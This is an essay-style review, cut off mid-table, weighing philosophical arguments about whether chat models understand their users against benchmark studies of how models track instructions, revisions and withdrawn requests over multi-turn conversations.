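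Chat models are also no longer trained only on form, since post-training rewards them for replies that people prefer. Millière and Buckner cite an argument that this selects for internal states that help a model be accurate about the world, and so gives those states the function of representing it. One could similarly argue that post-training selects for states that track what users want. But people may also prefer replies that merely sound attentive, so that argument depends on what the reward measured.

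In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which describes a language model as stitching together linguistic forms according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. People often use "stochastic parrot" to mean that models repeat memorized text, but Millière and Buckner note that the paper's main concern was meaning. Bender and her colleagues also argue that readers tend to find meaning in fluent text whether or not anyone meant anything by it. This is a good reason to distrust a user's feeling that a model has understood, but it does not apply to measures such as a count of the salty dishes left on the menu.

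### From what models do to what they know and want

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to argue from behaviour to beliefs and desires. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance towards a system assumes that it is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player cannot predict a computer's moves from its circuits, but can predict them fairly well by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour over a wide range of cases, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it does.

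In the dinner conversation, someone taking this stance would assume that the model knows about the diet and the budget and wants to help, and so predict that it will replace the soup with something cheap and unsalted. If predictions like this keep succeeding, including in unusual conversations, the model interprets its users, on Dennett's view.

An obvious objection to Dennett's view is that it makes minds too common. Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy as saying that even thermostats can have beliefs, and responds that any theory with this consequence is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. Dennett can reply that a short description of a thermostat's mechanism lets us predict everything that treating it as a believer would. That reply will not work for Block's machine, because treating it as a believer lets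 us predict its conversation as well as we can predict a person's.

It is also an open question how well the intentional stance predicts the behavior of chat models. Millière and Buckner report the concern that models' answers vary too much with the wording of a prompt for the models to have stable beliefs. If a model says a soup is salty when asked one way and that it suits a low-salt diet when asked another, no single set of beliefs will predict both answers. Shanahan (2022) goes further in *Talking About Large Language Models*, writing that even under the intentional stance, a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not know that a person is asking the questions or understand what that person wants to know.

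Cappelen and Dever think that all this theorizing starts in the wrong place. Their own argument begins with observations that anyone can make:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, and whatever acts has intentions and therefore goals.
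3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. It is, in their phrase, a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

Cappelen and Dever claim that conversing well is strong evidence of having a mind, though not the same as having one. If someone finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, it is reasonable to suspect him even though he could be innocent. In the same way, they argue, the mere possibility of a Chinese room or of Block's machine does not weaken the evidence that ChatGPT has a mind. A sceptic has to find a specific feature that minds require and show that ChatGPT lacks it. This seems right, and it means that the thought experiments are a much weaker objection than their fame suggests.

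The first premise is much weaker. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, with a success rate they would put well above 99%. People attribute beliefs to one another and to dogs, but almost never to refrigerators. However, none of these cases involves something trained on a vast amount of human conversation. Someone who has only ever seen real flowers may recognize flowers almost perfectly and still be fooled by silk ones. Cappelen and Dever admit that if people detect minds through some other feature that usually accompanies them, they may be unreliable when only one of the two is present, but they doubt that people detect minds this way. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), by contrast, holds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a habit of treating them as human.

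Their example of a correction is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. ChatGPT attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell, the user replies that Gareth Evans wrote it, and ChatGPT responds with an apology, thanks and the corrected name. That response is very predictable. The example would be more informative if the book had also appeared earlier in a reading list of McDowell's works and ChatGPT had removed it without a reminder.

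### Playing a character who understands

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose a third position. The software puts a description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the model continues as such an assistant would. It says that Paris is the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say so. On this account, we can say that the assistant believes things and understands the user, much as we say that Hamlet suspects his uncle, without implying that the model literally believes or understands anything.

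Unlike an actor with a script, the model does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is asked to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the model, they say, only makes each answer consistent with the previous ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits. Regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if the model had picked one at the start.

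The same test could be applied to the dinner conversation. Suppose the model has given a price for the seven dinners without saying how many people it covers. The user asks, and then regenerates the answer twenty times. If the model says "one" about half the time and "two" the other half, it had not settled on how many people would eat when it gave the price. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid the problem by writing the object down in a hidden note. Reasoning models now write such notes. The researchers also say that their account is about base models and that it is unclear how well it applies after post-training.

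For some abilities, though, it is hard to play a character who has them without having them. An actor can play a surgeon without knowing surgery, but nobody can play a chess master through a whole game against a real opponent without making good moves. A conversation is more like the chess game, because the user can say anything. To play an assistant who has grasped that the dinners must be low in salt, the model has to find the salty dishes. The role-play account is therefore convincing when applied to the model's kind words for the grandmother, which need not express concern. It is less convincing as a reason to doubt that something in the system has worked out what the user wants. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that the line between really acting for oneself and role-playing it starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play has effects in the world.

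### From the training goal to the mechanism

Many people who doubt that chat models understand anything argue that because developers train the models to predict the next word, the models only complete patterns. Cappelen and Dever collect examples of this argument from journalists and researchers, including "autocomplete on steroids" and "just spicy autocomplete". They object that being one thing does not prevent something from also being another. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but not just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is still worth a hundred dollars.

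The argument needs a further premise, that a system trained to do something does nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which has goals other than predicting the next word. It also treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Training favours any mechanism that improves the predictions. Suppose the training text includes a restaurant scene where a customer orders soup and fish, cancels the soup, and later asks for the bill. A model that tracks the order will predict the items on the bill better than one that does not. But a model could also do fairly well just by learning that items near the word "cancel" tend not to appear again. The training goal does not determine which of these the model learns.

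Shanahan's 2022 paper says that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because all it does at a fundamental level is predict sequences. Readers took this to mean that language models are only sequence predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects that reading and says he was concerned with how people use words like "know", not with the ultimate nature of the systems. He also notes that "large language model" strictly means a function that maps a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, though people often use the term for the much larger systems built around that function. A claim about the function may therefore not hold for a chat product with notes and memory.

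If the training goal leaves the mechanism open, interpreting a user and completing patterns may be compatible. A model could predict a good continuation by keeping a record of what the user wants. It would then be completing a pattern in the everyday sense, but not in the stricter sense that rules out any usable record. A model could also do both in one reply, for example by keeping a record of the budget but writing the sentence about the grandmother without using any such record. People mix the two as well. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people more readily accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and others in which language models show the same bias.

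Showing that a model could have learned to keep a record does not show that it has. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who accepts that models produce new text but thinks they succeed mainly on cases similar to their training examples and fail on really different ones. Small changes in wording can make a model's performance collapse, which supports this view. Models that solved advanced mathematics problems have failed on variations of the old trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

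Even a mechanism that looks like a record may be more piecemeal. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they changed the activity for one square, the model's next move fitted the changed board. The model seemed to have learned a map of the board. According to Millière and Buckner, however, later work suggests that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together predict reliably. A chat model might similarly have separate rules for "forget that", "actually" and "on second thought". These could give the same results as a record in most conversations, but fail when a user withdraws a request without such a phrase, for example by mentioning that the butcher has already delivered.

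Shallow rules may also be only a stage in training. Millière and Buckner describe a model that learned to trace the values of variables through short computer programs, first with shallow rules and later with a general method that worked whatever the variables were. They are cautious about whether this carries over to models trained on ordinary text. There is evidence that such models can have a general method for logical arguments, but that what they have learned about the world can still override it. In the dinner conversation, a model might have a good way of keeping track of the diet and still leave soy sauce in the stir-fry because stir-fries almost always contain it.

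### What each side would accept as evidence

Searle would accept no behaviour as evidence that a program is enough for understanding. He would also reject evidence from the program's internal workings, which he considers only more symbol manipulation. To show that a machine understands, one would have to show that its hardware has the same causal powers as a brain. Someone who agrees with Searle can still ask which models take the ham off the menu, but they would have to describe the answer as a fact about how well models imitate understanding.

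Bender and Koller's position is similar for a system trained only on text, because they claim to know in advance that it cannot learn meaning. Today's chat models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, contrary to the ending of the octopus story, but this does not affect the argument. Evidence about training could affect it, such as evidence that post-training connects a model's words with what people were trying to get across.

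Dennett holds that behaviour is the only possible evidence of understanding, and it can count against a model as well as for it. If a model stops keeping to the budget when a request is reworded, the prediction that it would stick to the budget has failed. Cappelen and Dever think that ordinary conversations already provide enough evidence, and they warn against concluding from mistakes that a system has no mind. Young children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a fair point about minds in general, but a mistake can still suggest that a system misunderstood a particular request. A model that keeps the ham may well have missed the point, as may a child who keeps putting on a coat after hearing that it is warm outside.

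Shanahan and colleagues would want to know whether a model gives the same answer when the reply is regenerated, but they would treat a consistent answer as a fact about the character the model plays. Block would accept behaviour only as evidence of the process behind it, so he would need a test that a shortcut would fail. Millière and Buckner recommend a similar approach, using new materials that cannot have been in the model's training data and experiments that change its internal activity to see how its replies are affected. Block and Dennett disagree about what understanding is, but both would have reason to try the remark about the butcher as a test.

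## Benchmarks and matched experiments on instructions spread over many turns

Researchers need many conversations and a consistent way to score the replies to expose a shortcut such as the "forget that" rule. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The simplest benchmarks put several instructions into a conversation and count how many the model's last reply satisfies. In a matched experiment, the model gets the same task once in a single message and once over several turns, which separates the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the task.

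### Counting satisfied instructions

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns. Each contains one to three instructions about the form of the answer, such as its length or the exact position of a keyword. A program checks the final reply, and the model passes only if it satisfies every instruction. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

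These scores are weaker evidence against the view that models understand their users than they appear, because most of the difficulty has little to do with understanding. Models passed only 33.4% of tasks with a single instruction. The average fell to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, mainly because there were more chances to miss one. Longer conversations did not lower the scores, and models violated instructions from the first turn no more often than recent ones, so they did not usually lose track of what the user had said. They had trouble with instructions such as putting a given word in an exact position, which many people would also get wrong unless they stopped to count.

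Xu and colleagues also wrote 1,471 tasks with instructions about content and manner, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience, and had other language models grade the replies. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 76.5% of the tasks. A model that meets most requirements can still fail many tasks. If it meets each of seven requirements 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it meets all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

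The conversations in *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the dinner example. Ye and colleagues studied failed conversations with a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring kinds of failure. To test for them, they wrote 209 new conversations in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long. The scores below are the highest and lowest among 22 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting.

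| Dimension | Example | Highest and lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | The user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, wants flowers for the home. Lilies are poisonous to cats. | 71.2, 19.2 |
| Precise execution | The final recipe has to follow dozens of rules that have piled up. | 87.4, 58.4 |
| Constraint synthesis | The user changes a price, then changes it back, and other prices depend on it. | 90.0, 19.6 |
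| Object localization | The user wants care notes for plants that fit several conditions at once. | 95.2, 44.4 |
| Action suppression | The user wants a quarantine plan for a batch of medicine, but none of the agreed triggers has occurred. | 64.8, 49.8 |
| Reference resolution | "It" refers to a rule from many turns ago, not to a more recent one. | 78.0, 20.8 |

These scores give partial credit. GPT-5.5 came first overall with 77.2%, but it got everything right in only 41.1% of its replies.

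If a single ability to keep track of what the user wants explained performance on all six dimensions, the same models should do well on each. Ye and colleagues compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two dimensions rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.90. Constraint synthesis, the dimension most like revising the dinner plan, correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with four of the others. With about 35 conversations per dimension, chance alone would lower these correlations somewhat, but they suggest several partly separate skills.

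A total score also doesn't show why a model failed, because different kinds of mistakes all simply lower it. In one flower conversation, Grok 4.5 remembered the cat and knew that lilies were poisonous, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats. It seems to have understood the user but either known too little about plants or failed to apply what it knew. After several price changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price that the user had already replaced. It failed to distinguish what was in effect from what somebody had merely said.

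The overall scores are even less informative, because Ye and colleagues chose the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty. Testing whether the conversation itself causes the failures requires a single-turn control, which states the same task in one message.

### One problem in five messages

The best-known experiment with such a control is by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took problems from existing benchmarks and cut each one into pieces they call shards. One of the problems is about Jay, who is getting ready for a snowball fight. In slightly different words, its shards are:

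1. When will Jay be ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

Since 8 snowballs melt every hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. But a model that has seen only the first four shards could reasonably answer three hours and would then have to revise that answer when the melting is mentioned.

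In the experiment, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards, and at each turn it chooses the one that best fits the conversation so far and rewords it slightly. The model under test is not told that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or no shards are left. The model's best answer counts, so it may get five attempts at Jay's problem in conversation but only one when it receives the whole problem at once.

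Laban and colleagues compared five conditions. The scores below are averages over four kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software, and solving school mathematics problems.

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original problem in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT | All the shards in one message, as a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
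| SHARDED | At most one new shard per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| RECAP | The same as SHARDED, then a final message that repeats every shard | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per message, with all the earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |

(The SNOWBALL condition has nothing to do with Jay.)

The main experiment tested 15 models in FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED, and added two tasks, describing tables and summarizing documents. Every model did worse on every task in SHARDED than in FULL. The average relative loss was 39%, but it varied a lot between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.8 to 36.3 on writing commands, but only from 54.8 to 46.2 on describing tables. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

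The CONCAT results rule out the explanation that SHARDED scores were low because splitting the problems damaged them. If "2 of them melt" were less clear than the original wording, or a shard had gone missing, models should also have done badly when given the shards as a list, but they kept 95.1% of their FULL score. That figure is high partly because Laban and colleagues discarded any problem whose CONCAT score in a trial was below 80% of its FULL score. But SHARDED used the same problems and shards as CONCAT, so the large difference between the two must come from spreading the shards over a conversation.

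In RECAP, the user responds to a failed conversation by saying that the earlier solutions were wrong and listing every shard again. The model then has all the requirements in one message, as in CONCAT, but it also has the earlier conversation. GPT-4o solved 43% of its failed cases this way. Its CONCAT score implies that it would have solved at least three quarters of them if it had received the list by itself. So something in the earlier conversation still contributed to the failures, even after the user had restated every requirement.

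Repeating the shards at every turn helped GPT-4o less. A sentence telling it that users might not give all the information at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average by about one point.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per condition. They call the 90th-percentile score the model's aptitude on that task, and the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability:

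aptitude = *P*₉₀, unreliability = *P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀.

When instructions were split over several turns (SHARDED) instead of given all at once (FULL), models' aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that models do worse in conversation mostly because they become less reliable, rather than less able.

It is easy to read too much into this result because most of the tasks are marked right or wrong. On such a task, a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A drop in success rate from nearly 100% to 60% therefore shows up entirely as unreliability. The figures do establish that the failures are spread across runs of the same tasks. If some problems were beyond the models in conversation, the models might instead have failed those every time and solved the rest every time.

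When Laban and colleagues minimized the randomness in sampling, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points in FULL but stayed at about 30 in SHARDED, so random sampling alone does not explain the unreliability in SHARDED. Small differences early in a conversation can apparently still lead to very different endings.

### Newer models

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the FULL and SHARDED tests on five models. From FULL to SHARDED, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These losses are in points, and Li and colleagues scored only the final reply, so they should not be compared with the 39%. Within this study, though, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is nearly a third smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 scored highest on FULL but did not have the smallest gap, so a model that is better at the tasks does not necessarily lose less when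 the instructions are spread over many turns.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) also reports the gap beyond the original six tasks, in question answering, whether or not the model can look things up in documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than those in these studies, so the current gap could be smaller.

### The model's own earlier replies

The snowball conversation probably went wrong because of the premature answer of three hours. Laban and colleagues found some support for this in the programming and mathematics tasks. The average score was 30.9 when a model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answers also got longer as the conversation went on. Even the correct programs were 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL, as if the models had kept patching an old draft when they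 should have started again.

Neither pattern proves that early answers cause the failures, because problems that invite early answers may also be harder. To test the cause, Li and colleagues took finished SHARDED conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. If the model's earlier replies were the whole problem, this should have removed most of the gap.

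The average score rose by only 2.7 points, compared with an average gap of nearly 19 points between FULL and SHARDED. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on writing commands and fell by 13.3 on programming, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping. About half of the failures on right-or-wrong tasks became successes, and 15% of the successes became failures. The test may also underestimate the harm that ordinary replies do, because a model that appears to have answered "Acknowledged" four times in a row in the edited conversation may be inclined to answer similarly a fifth time.

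Li and colleagues then removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations where a model had done clearly worse than when given the full problem. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one removal improved the outcome, though most removals made no difference. Trying many removals gives a model many new chances to succeed by luck, but in a smaller check with one model, removing a reply improved the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation did.

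A model's earlier replies influence its later ones, sometimes for the worse, but they are not the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues also found mixed effects in Hy-MultiTurn. Keeping the model's earlier replies helped it remember details like the cat, while removing them helped it stick to the latest prices.

Earlier turns in a conversation can lower the quality of a reply even when the final question doesn't depend on them. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) placed up to seven related questions and answers before a final question that made sense by itself. Another model then compared each tested model's reply with the reply it gave to the final question alone. If the two kinds of reply were equally good, those given in conversation would win half of the comparisons. GPT-5 Chat's won 40.2%, and GPT-5.2's won 47.6%.

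This result is less clear than the others because the comparison does not correct for length. A good reply late in a conversation may be shorter, since the user has already read the background, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models acting as judges prefer longer replies.

### Is it a mismatch of intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think that Laban and colleagues have misdescribed the problem. In their view, the models are perfectly able to do the tasks but misjudge what this user wants. They divide the probability of a reply *R*, given the context *C*, into two parts:

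*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) · *P*(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over the things the user might intend, *I*. The factor *P*(*I* | *C*) is how likely the model is to settle on a given intention, and *P*(*R* | *I*) is how likely it is to produce the reply once it has. Liu and colleagues argue that *P*(*R* | *I*) stays about the same in a long conversation while *P*(*I* | *C*) gets worse, because users express themselves in fragments and leave things out. The model then falls back on what an average user would want. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, since the missing information is simply not in the context.

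That cannot be the right account of this experiment, because a SHARDED conversation fails only after the user has run out of shards, and by then the model has received everything. The simulated user sometimes reveals only part of a shard, but in a manual check this kind of error rarely affected the outcome. With CONCAT, the same sentences are enough for nearly full marks. Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues themselves write that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them.

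That weaker claim is more plausible. Suppose the model has answered "three hours", and the user says only that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The user has not said that three hours is wrong, so the model might take the remark as an extra detail. In Lewis's terms, the unchallenged mistake has become part of the conversational score. But this explanation does not apply to RECAP, where the user says outright that the earlier answers were wrong, and GPT-4o still failed more than half of the time.

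To test their idea, Liu and colleagues added a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the first model to answer. The mediator follows a few rules that a third model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the full versions of the same problems. On four tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 91% with full instructions, 48.5% in conversation, and 72.6% in conversation with the mediator. With GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model, the mediator recovered a similar share, about 60%, of the points lost in conversation. An ordinary summary of the conversation or a memory system helped GPT-4o-mini very little.

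The mediator works only because the conversation already contains the information it needs. Liu and colleagues describe its rules as capturing a particular user's habits, but the example they print is an instruction to collect the facts from the user's messages, ignore the assistant's replies, and end with the original question. That is good advice for reading almost any of these conversations, whoever the user is.

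Even if Liu and colleagues are right that the models misjudge intentions but are otherwise capable, misjudging intentions is still a failure to understand the user. A model with this problem can calculate Jay's snowballs but cannot tell which calculation the user needs.

### Training that narrows the gap

Better training can also close most of the gap, contrary to what Liu and colleagues predicted. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five fairly small models on example conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for the missing detail, until it has enough information to answer. This step alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on mathematics problems in SHARDED form from 44.7% to 55.6%.

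In the next stage, each model answered a problem in the CONCAT form and was then trained to give each token of that answer about the same probability at the end of a SHARDED conversation. The conversation included the model's own earlier replies, so the model learned to reach the right answer despite them. Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.7%, almost the same as its original CONCAT score of 71.5%. Across the five models, the training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap.

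Since the teacher was the same model with the same information, the training did not need to add any knowledge of mathematics. When Chen and colleagues had a larger model teach a smaller one in the usual way, the smaller one got worse. With brief extra training on at most about 200 examples, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and commands. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 38.5% to 82.2% on database queries. This recovery makes it unlikely that the models had learned only a trick for mathematics problems.

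Graf and colleagues added 10,000 artificial conversations to the post-training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The model's replies in conversation then beat its own single-turn replies in 42.9% of comparisons, up from 30.1%. At least part of the gap therefore seems to arise because developers train models mostly on single questions and answers. The model did somewhat worse, though, on tests of general knowledge and single-turn instructions.

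### What the two readings make of the gap

The gap is to be expected if models only complete patterns. A problem stated in full in one message looks like a textbook exercise, which is usually followed by a solution. A problem that arrives in pieces, with a wrong answer in the middle, looks more like a conversation in which somebody keeps adjusting a draft. The user wants the same thing in both cases, but different text usually follows. A model that worked from a record of what the user wants should do about equally well on both.

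Defenders of the interpretive reading can say that models do interpret users, but unreliably. GPT-4o still solved 59.1% of the tasks in SHARDED, and most of these would be hard to solve without combining several of the user's messages. A person who has already answered "three hours" may also be slow to give up that answer. On this view, the gap measures how often interpretation fails, and the success of the later training shows that it can fail less often.

 

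The gap is good evidence that these models do not reliably work out what a user wants over several turns, but much weaker evidence that they never do.

The studies above compare models with other models or with themselves, not with people answering the same shards. Laban and colleagues mention an experiment with people in the user's role, who passed on a complete instruction in only 34% of conversations. A fair comparison would put people in the assistant's role and have them reply after every message, as the models must, because someone who reads the whole snowball conversation at the end has no early answer of their own to give up. Most adults would probably still revise their answer from three hours to five, but it is less obvious how programmers would do on a function whose specification arrived in eight pieces.

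The SHARDED conversations also leave out much of what makes the dinner conversation difficult, because the user never takes anything back. Laban and colleagues required that the shards after the first make sense in any order. A model could get a perfect score by applying everything the user has said. In the dinner conversation, that method would produce seven cheap, low-salt, vegetarian meals, although the user had gone back to meat.

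The training by Chen and colleagues might have taught models only to collect requirements in this way. In one small test, however, the simulated user gave some false numbers and corrected them later, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate as it was without the false numbers. But a user who replaces one number with another says exactly what has changed, which is much easier to follow than an indirect withdrawal.

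## Experiments in which the user changes the plan

When a user drops an idea, such as the vegetarian week, the words stay in the conversation, and the model has to infer that they no longer apply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, call failing to do this "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion". Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, tests for it with 414 tasks adapted from the problems that Laban and colleagues had split into shards.

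### Four bags or two

In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the chef spends 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. The simulated user asks how much the chef spent and then supplies the facts one message at a time. After the message about the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways. Only the final reply is scored, and the scores are averages over eight models and all the tasks.

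| Condition | What the user does next | Correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Goes on to the weight and the price | $300 | 55.43% |
| Neutral | Asks two questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters, then goes on | $300 | 51.00% |
| Retained | Suggests 2 bags, says to ignore that, then goes on | $300 | 47.37% |
| Revised | Suggests 2 bags, accepts the change, then goes on | $150 | 49.88% |

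With the whole task in a single message, the models averaged 91.73%. They averaged 90.85% when that message simply gave the revised figure, so the revised tasks are not noticeably harder. Most of the drop in scores comes from spreading a task over several turns, whether or not the user changes anything.

Chen and colleagues also put the change of mind into a single message. After the full problem, the user has a "last minute thought" that the chef bought 2 bags, and then accepts or rejects it. Accuracy was 85.11% when the user accepted and 84.21% when the user rejected. A rejected suggestion therefore cost 7.5 points within one message, almost as much as the 8.1 points between Original and Retained. A discarded idea can evidently throw a model off even when the model has no earlier reply of its own to defend. (There may also be a duller cause. Replies to single messages could be at most 1,000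 tokens long, including any reasoning, and some models may have run out of room while sorting out the change.)

### What the scores rule out

A model that always used the latest number mentioned would use 2 bags in Retained and answer $150. It would fail nearly every Retained task and do as well in Revised as in Neutral. A model that stuck to the first number would fail nearly every Revised task and do as well in Retained as in Neutral. A model that tracked what the user wanted would do equally well in Retained and Neutral, because both add two messages and leave the task unchanged.

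The observed difference between Neutral and Retained is 3.63 points. If the whole difference came from models following the rejected suggestion, they would have followed it in about 7% of the conversations they would otherwise have got right (3.63 ÷ 51.00). So on average, models are much closer to faithful tracking than to either of the crude rules.

A shortcut such as the "forget that" rule would also do well on Intent-Eval, because every rejection in it is explicit, comes directly after the suggestion, and uses words such as "Ignore that revision". None is as indirect as the remark about the butcher.

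People can also take back something they only implied. Someone who says that some of the dinners were a success implies that not all were, and can cancel that implication by adding that they all were. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) reports that models are worse than people at recognizing such cancellations and have trouble reconciling explicit updates with what came before.

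The results also vary widely around the average of 3.63 points. In the programming tasks, where the suggestion concerns the name of a function, some models did far worse after the harmless questions than after a rejected suggestion. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 58% in Neutral and 81% in Retained, so Neutral is a poor baseline for these tasks. In the other three kinds of task, the confusion was much weaker in the stronger models but still present. The two smallest models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, lost 11.0 points between Neutral and Retained, while the other six lost 3.7.

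### What the wrong answers contain

Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that a model had solved in Original but failed in Retained or Revised. Across ten models, 59.63% of the new errors in Retained contained the rejected suggestion, and 30.97% of those in Revised contained the requirement the user had replaced. In one Retained conversation, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the user asks how much more Jairus earns for 20 tasks. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus, then says the revision does not work. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6.

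That is a clear case of the confusion, but the percentages are not limited to clear cases. The automatic check searched the whole reply, including explanations and code comments, so it would also flag a model that mentioned $0.90 only to set it aside. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) uses a better criterion, under which a model that mentions a withdrawn requirement, for instance to explain its withdrawal, has not gone back to following it.

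Many of the new errors may also have little to do with the rejected suggestion. The ten models made 748 new errors in Retained, but judging by their total scores, they also solved about 345 tasks there that they had failed in Original. Because so many results changed in both directions, some of the 748 errors would probably have occurred after any two extra messages.

Several rejected suggestions do more damage than one. In another test, the user made and rejected up to four different suggestions about the same detail. The main version used four fairly small open models. Their average score fell from 47.58% to 32.19% after one rejected suggestion and 27.08% after two, then barely changed, ending at 26.81%. The same number of harmless questions lowered it only to 39.45%. If the models gave more weight to an idea each time the user mentioned it, their scores might have kept falling. However,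 each suggestion contained a new value, so no single wrong answer gained support.

### Low scores before anything changes

Even in Original, the eight models averaged only about 46% on writing commands for other software and 39% on database queries. The scoring may partly explain these low averages. In one of the command tasks, the user wants the areas of three triangular gardens, and a reply passes only if it contains all three function calls. If the user mentions the gardens one at a time, a model may write the first two calls in earlier replies and only the third in its final reply. That final reply would fail, even though many users would be satisfied.

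The paper's appendices describe the scoring in detail but do not analyse the failures in Original, so the question remains open. Two results give this explanation some indirect support. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall score but the highest on commands. Scores on commands also rose when Li and colleagues blanked out the models' earlier replies, which makes sense if models otherwise leave out calls they have already written.

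But Laban and colleagues counted the best reply in each conversation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did badly on commands, so counting only the final reply cannot be the whole explanation. The requirement that one reply contain every call may matter more than which reply counts.

Five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Gemma 4, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks. Such close agreement suggests an obstacle in the tasks or the scoring, since five models are unlikely to misunderstand their users equally often. Missing calls cannot be the obstacle, because a query is a single statement. The differences between conditions are still informative because the same scoring applies to all of them, but a score of 42% does not mean that a model misunderstood the user 58% of the time.

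### Correcting a detail and switching the task

Users also move from one task to another while keeping some of their requirements. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) distinguish three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may reveal that they are vegan, revise New York to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. To test these changes, they built conversations backwards from existing benchmark problems. Each conversation ends with the user wanting exactly what the original problem requires, so the original scoring still applies.

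The main test includes two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven user messages. The table gives GPT 5.5's scores in that test and in versions with only one kind of change.

| Task | One message | Two reveals | Two revisions | Two switches | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
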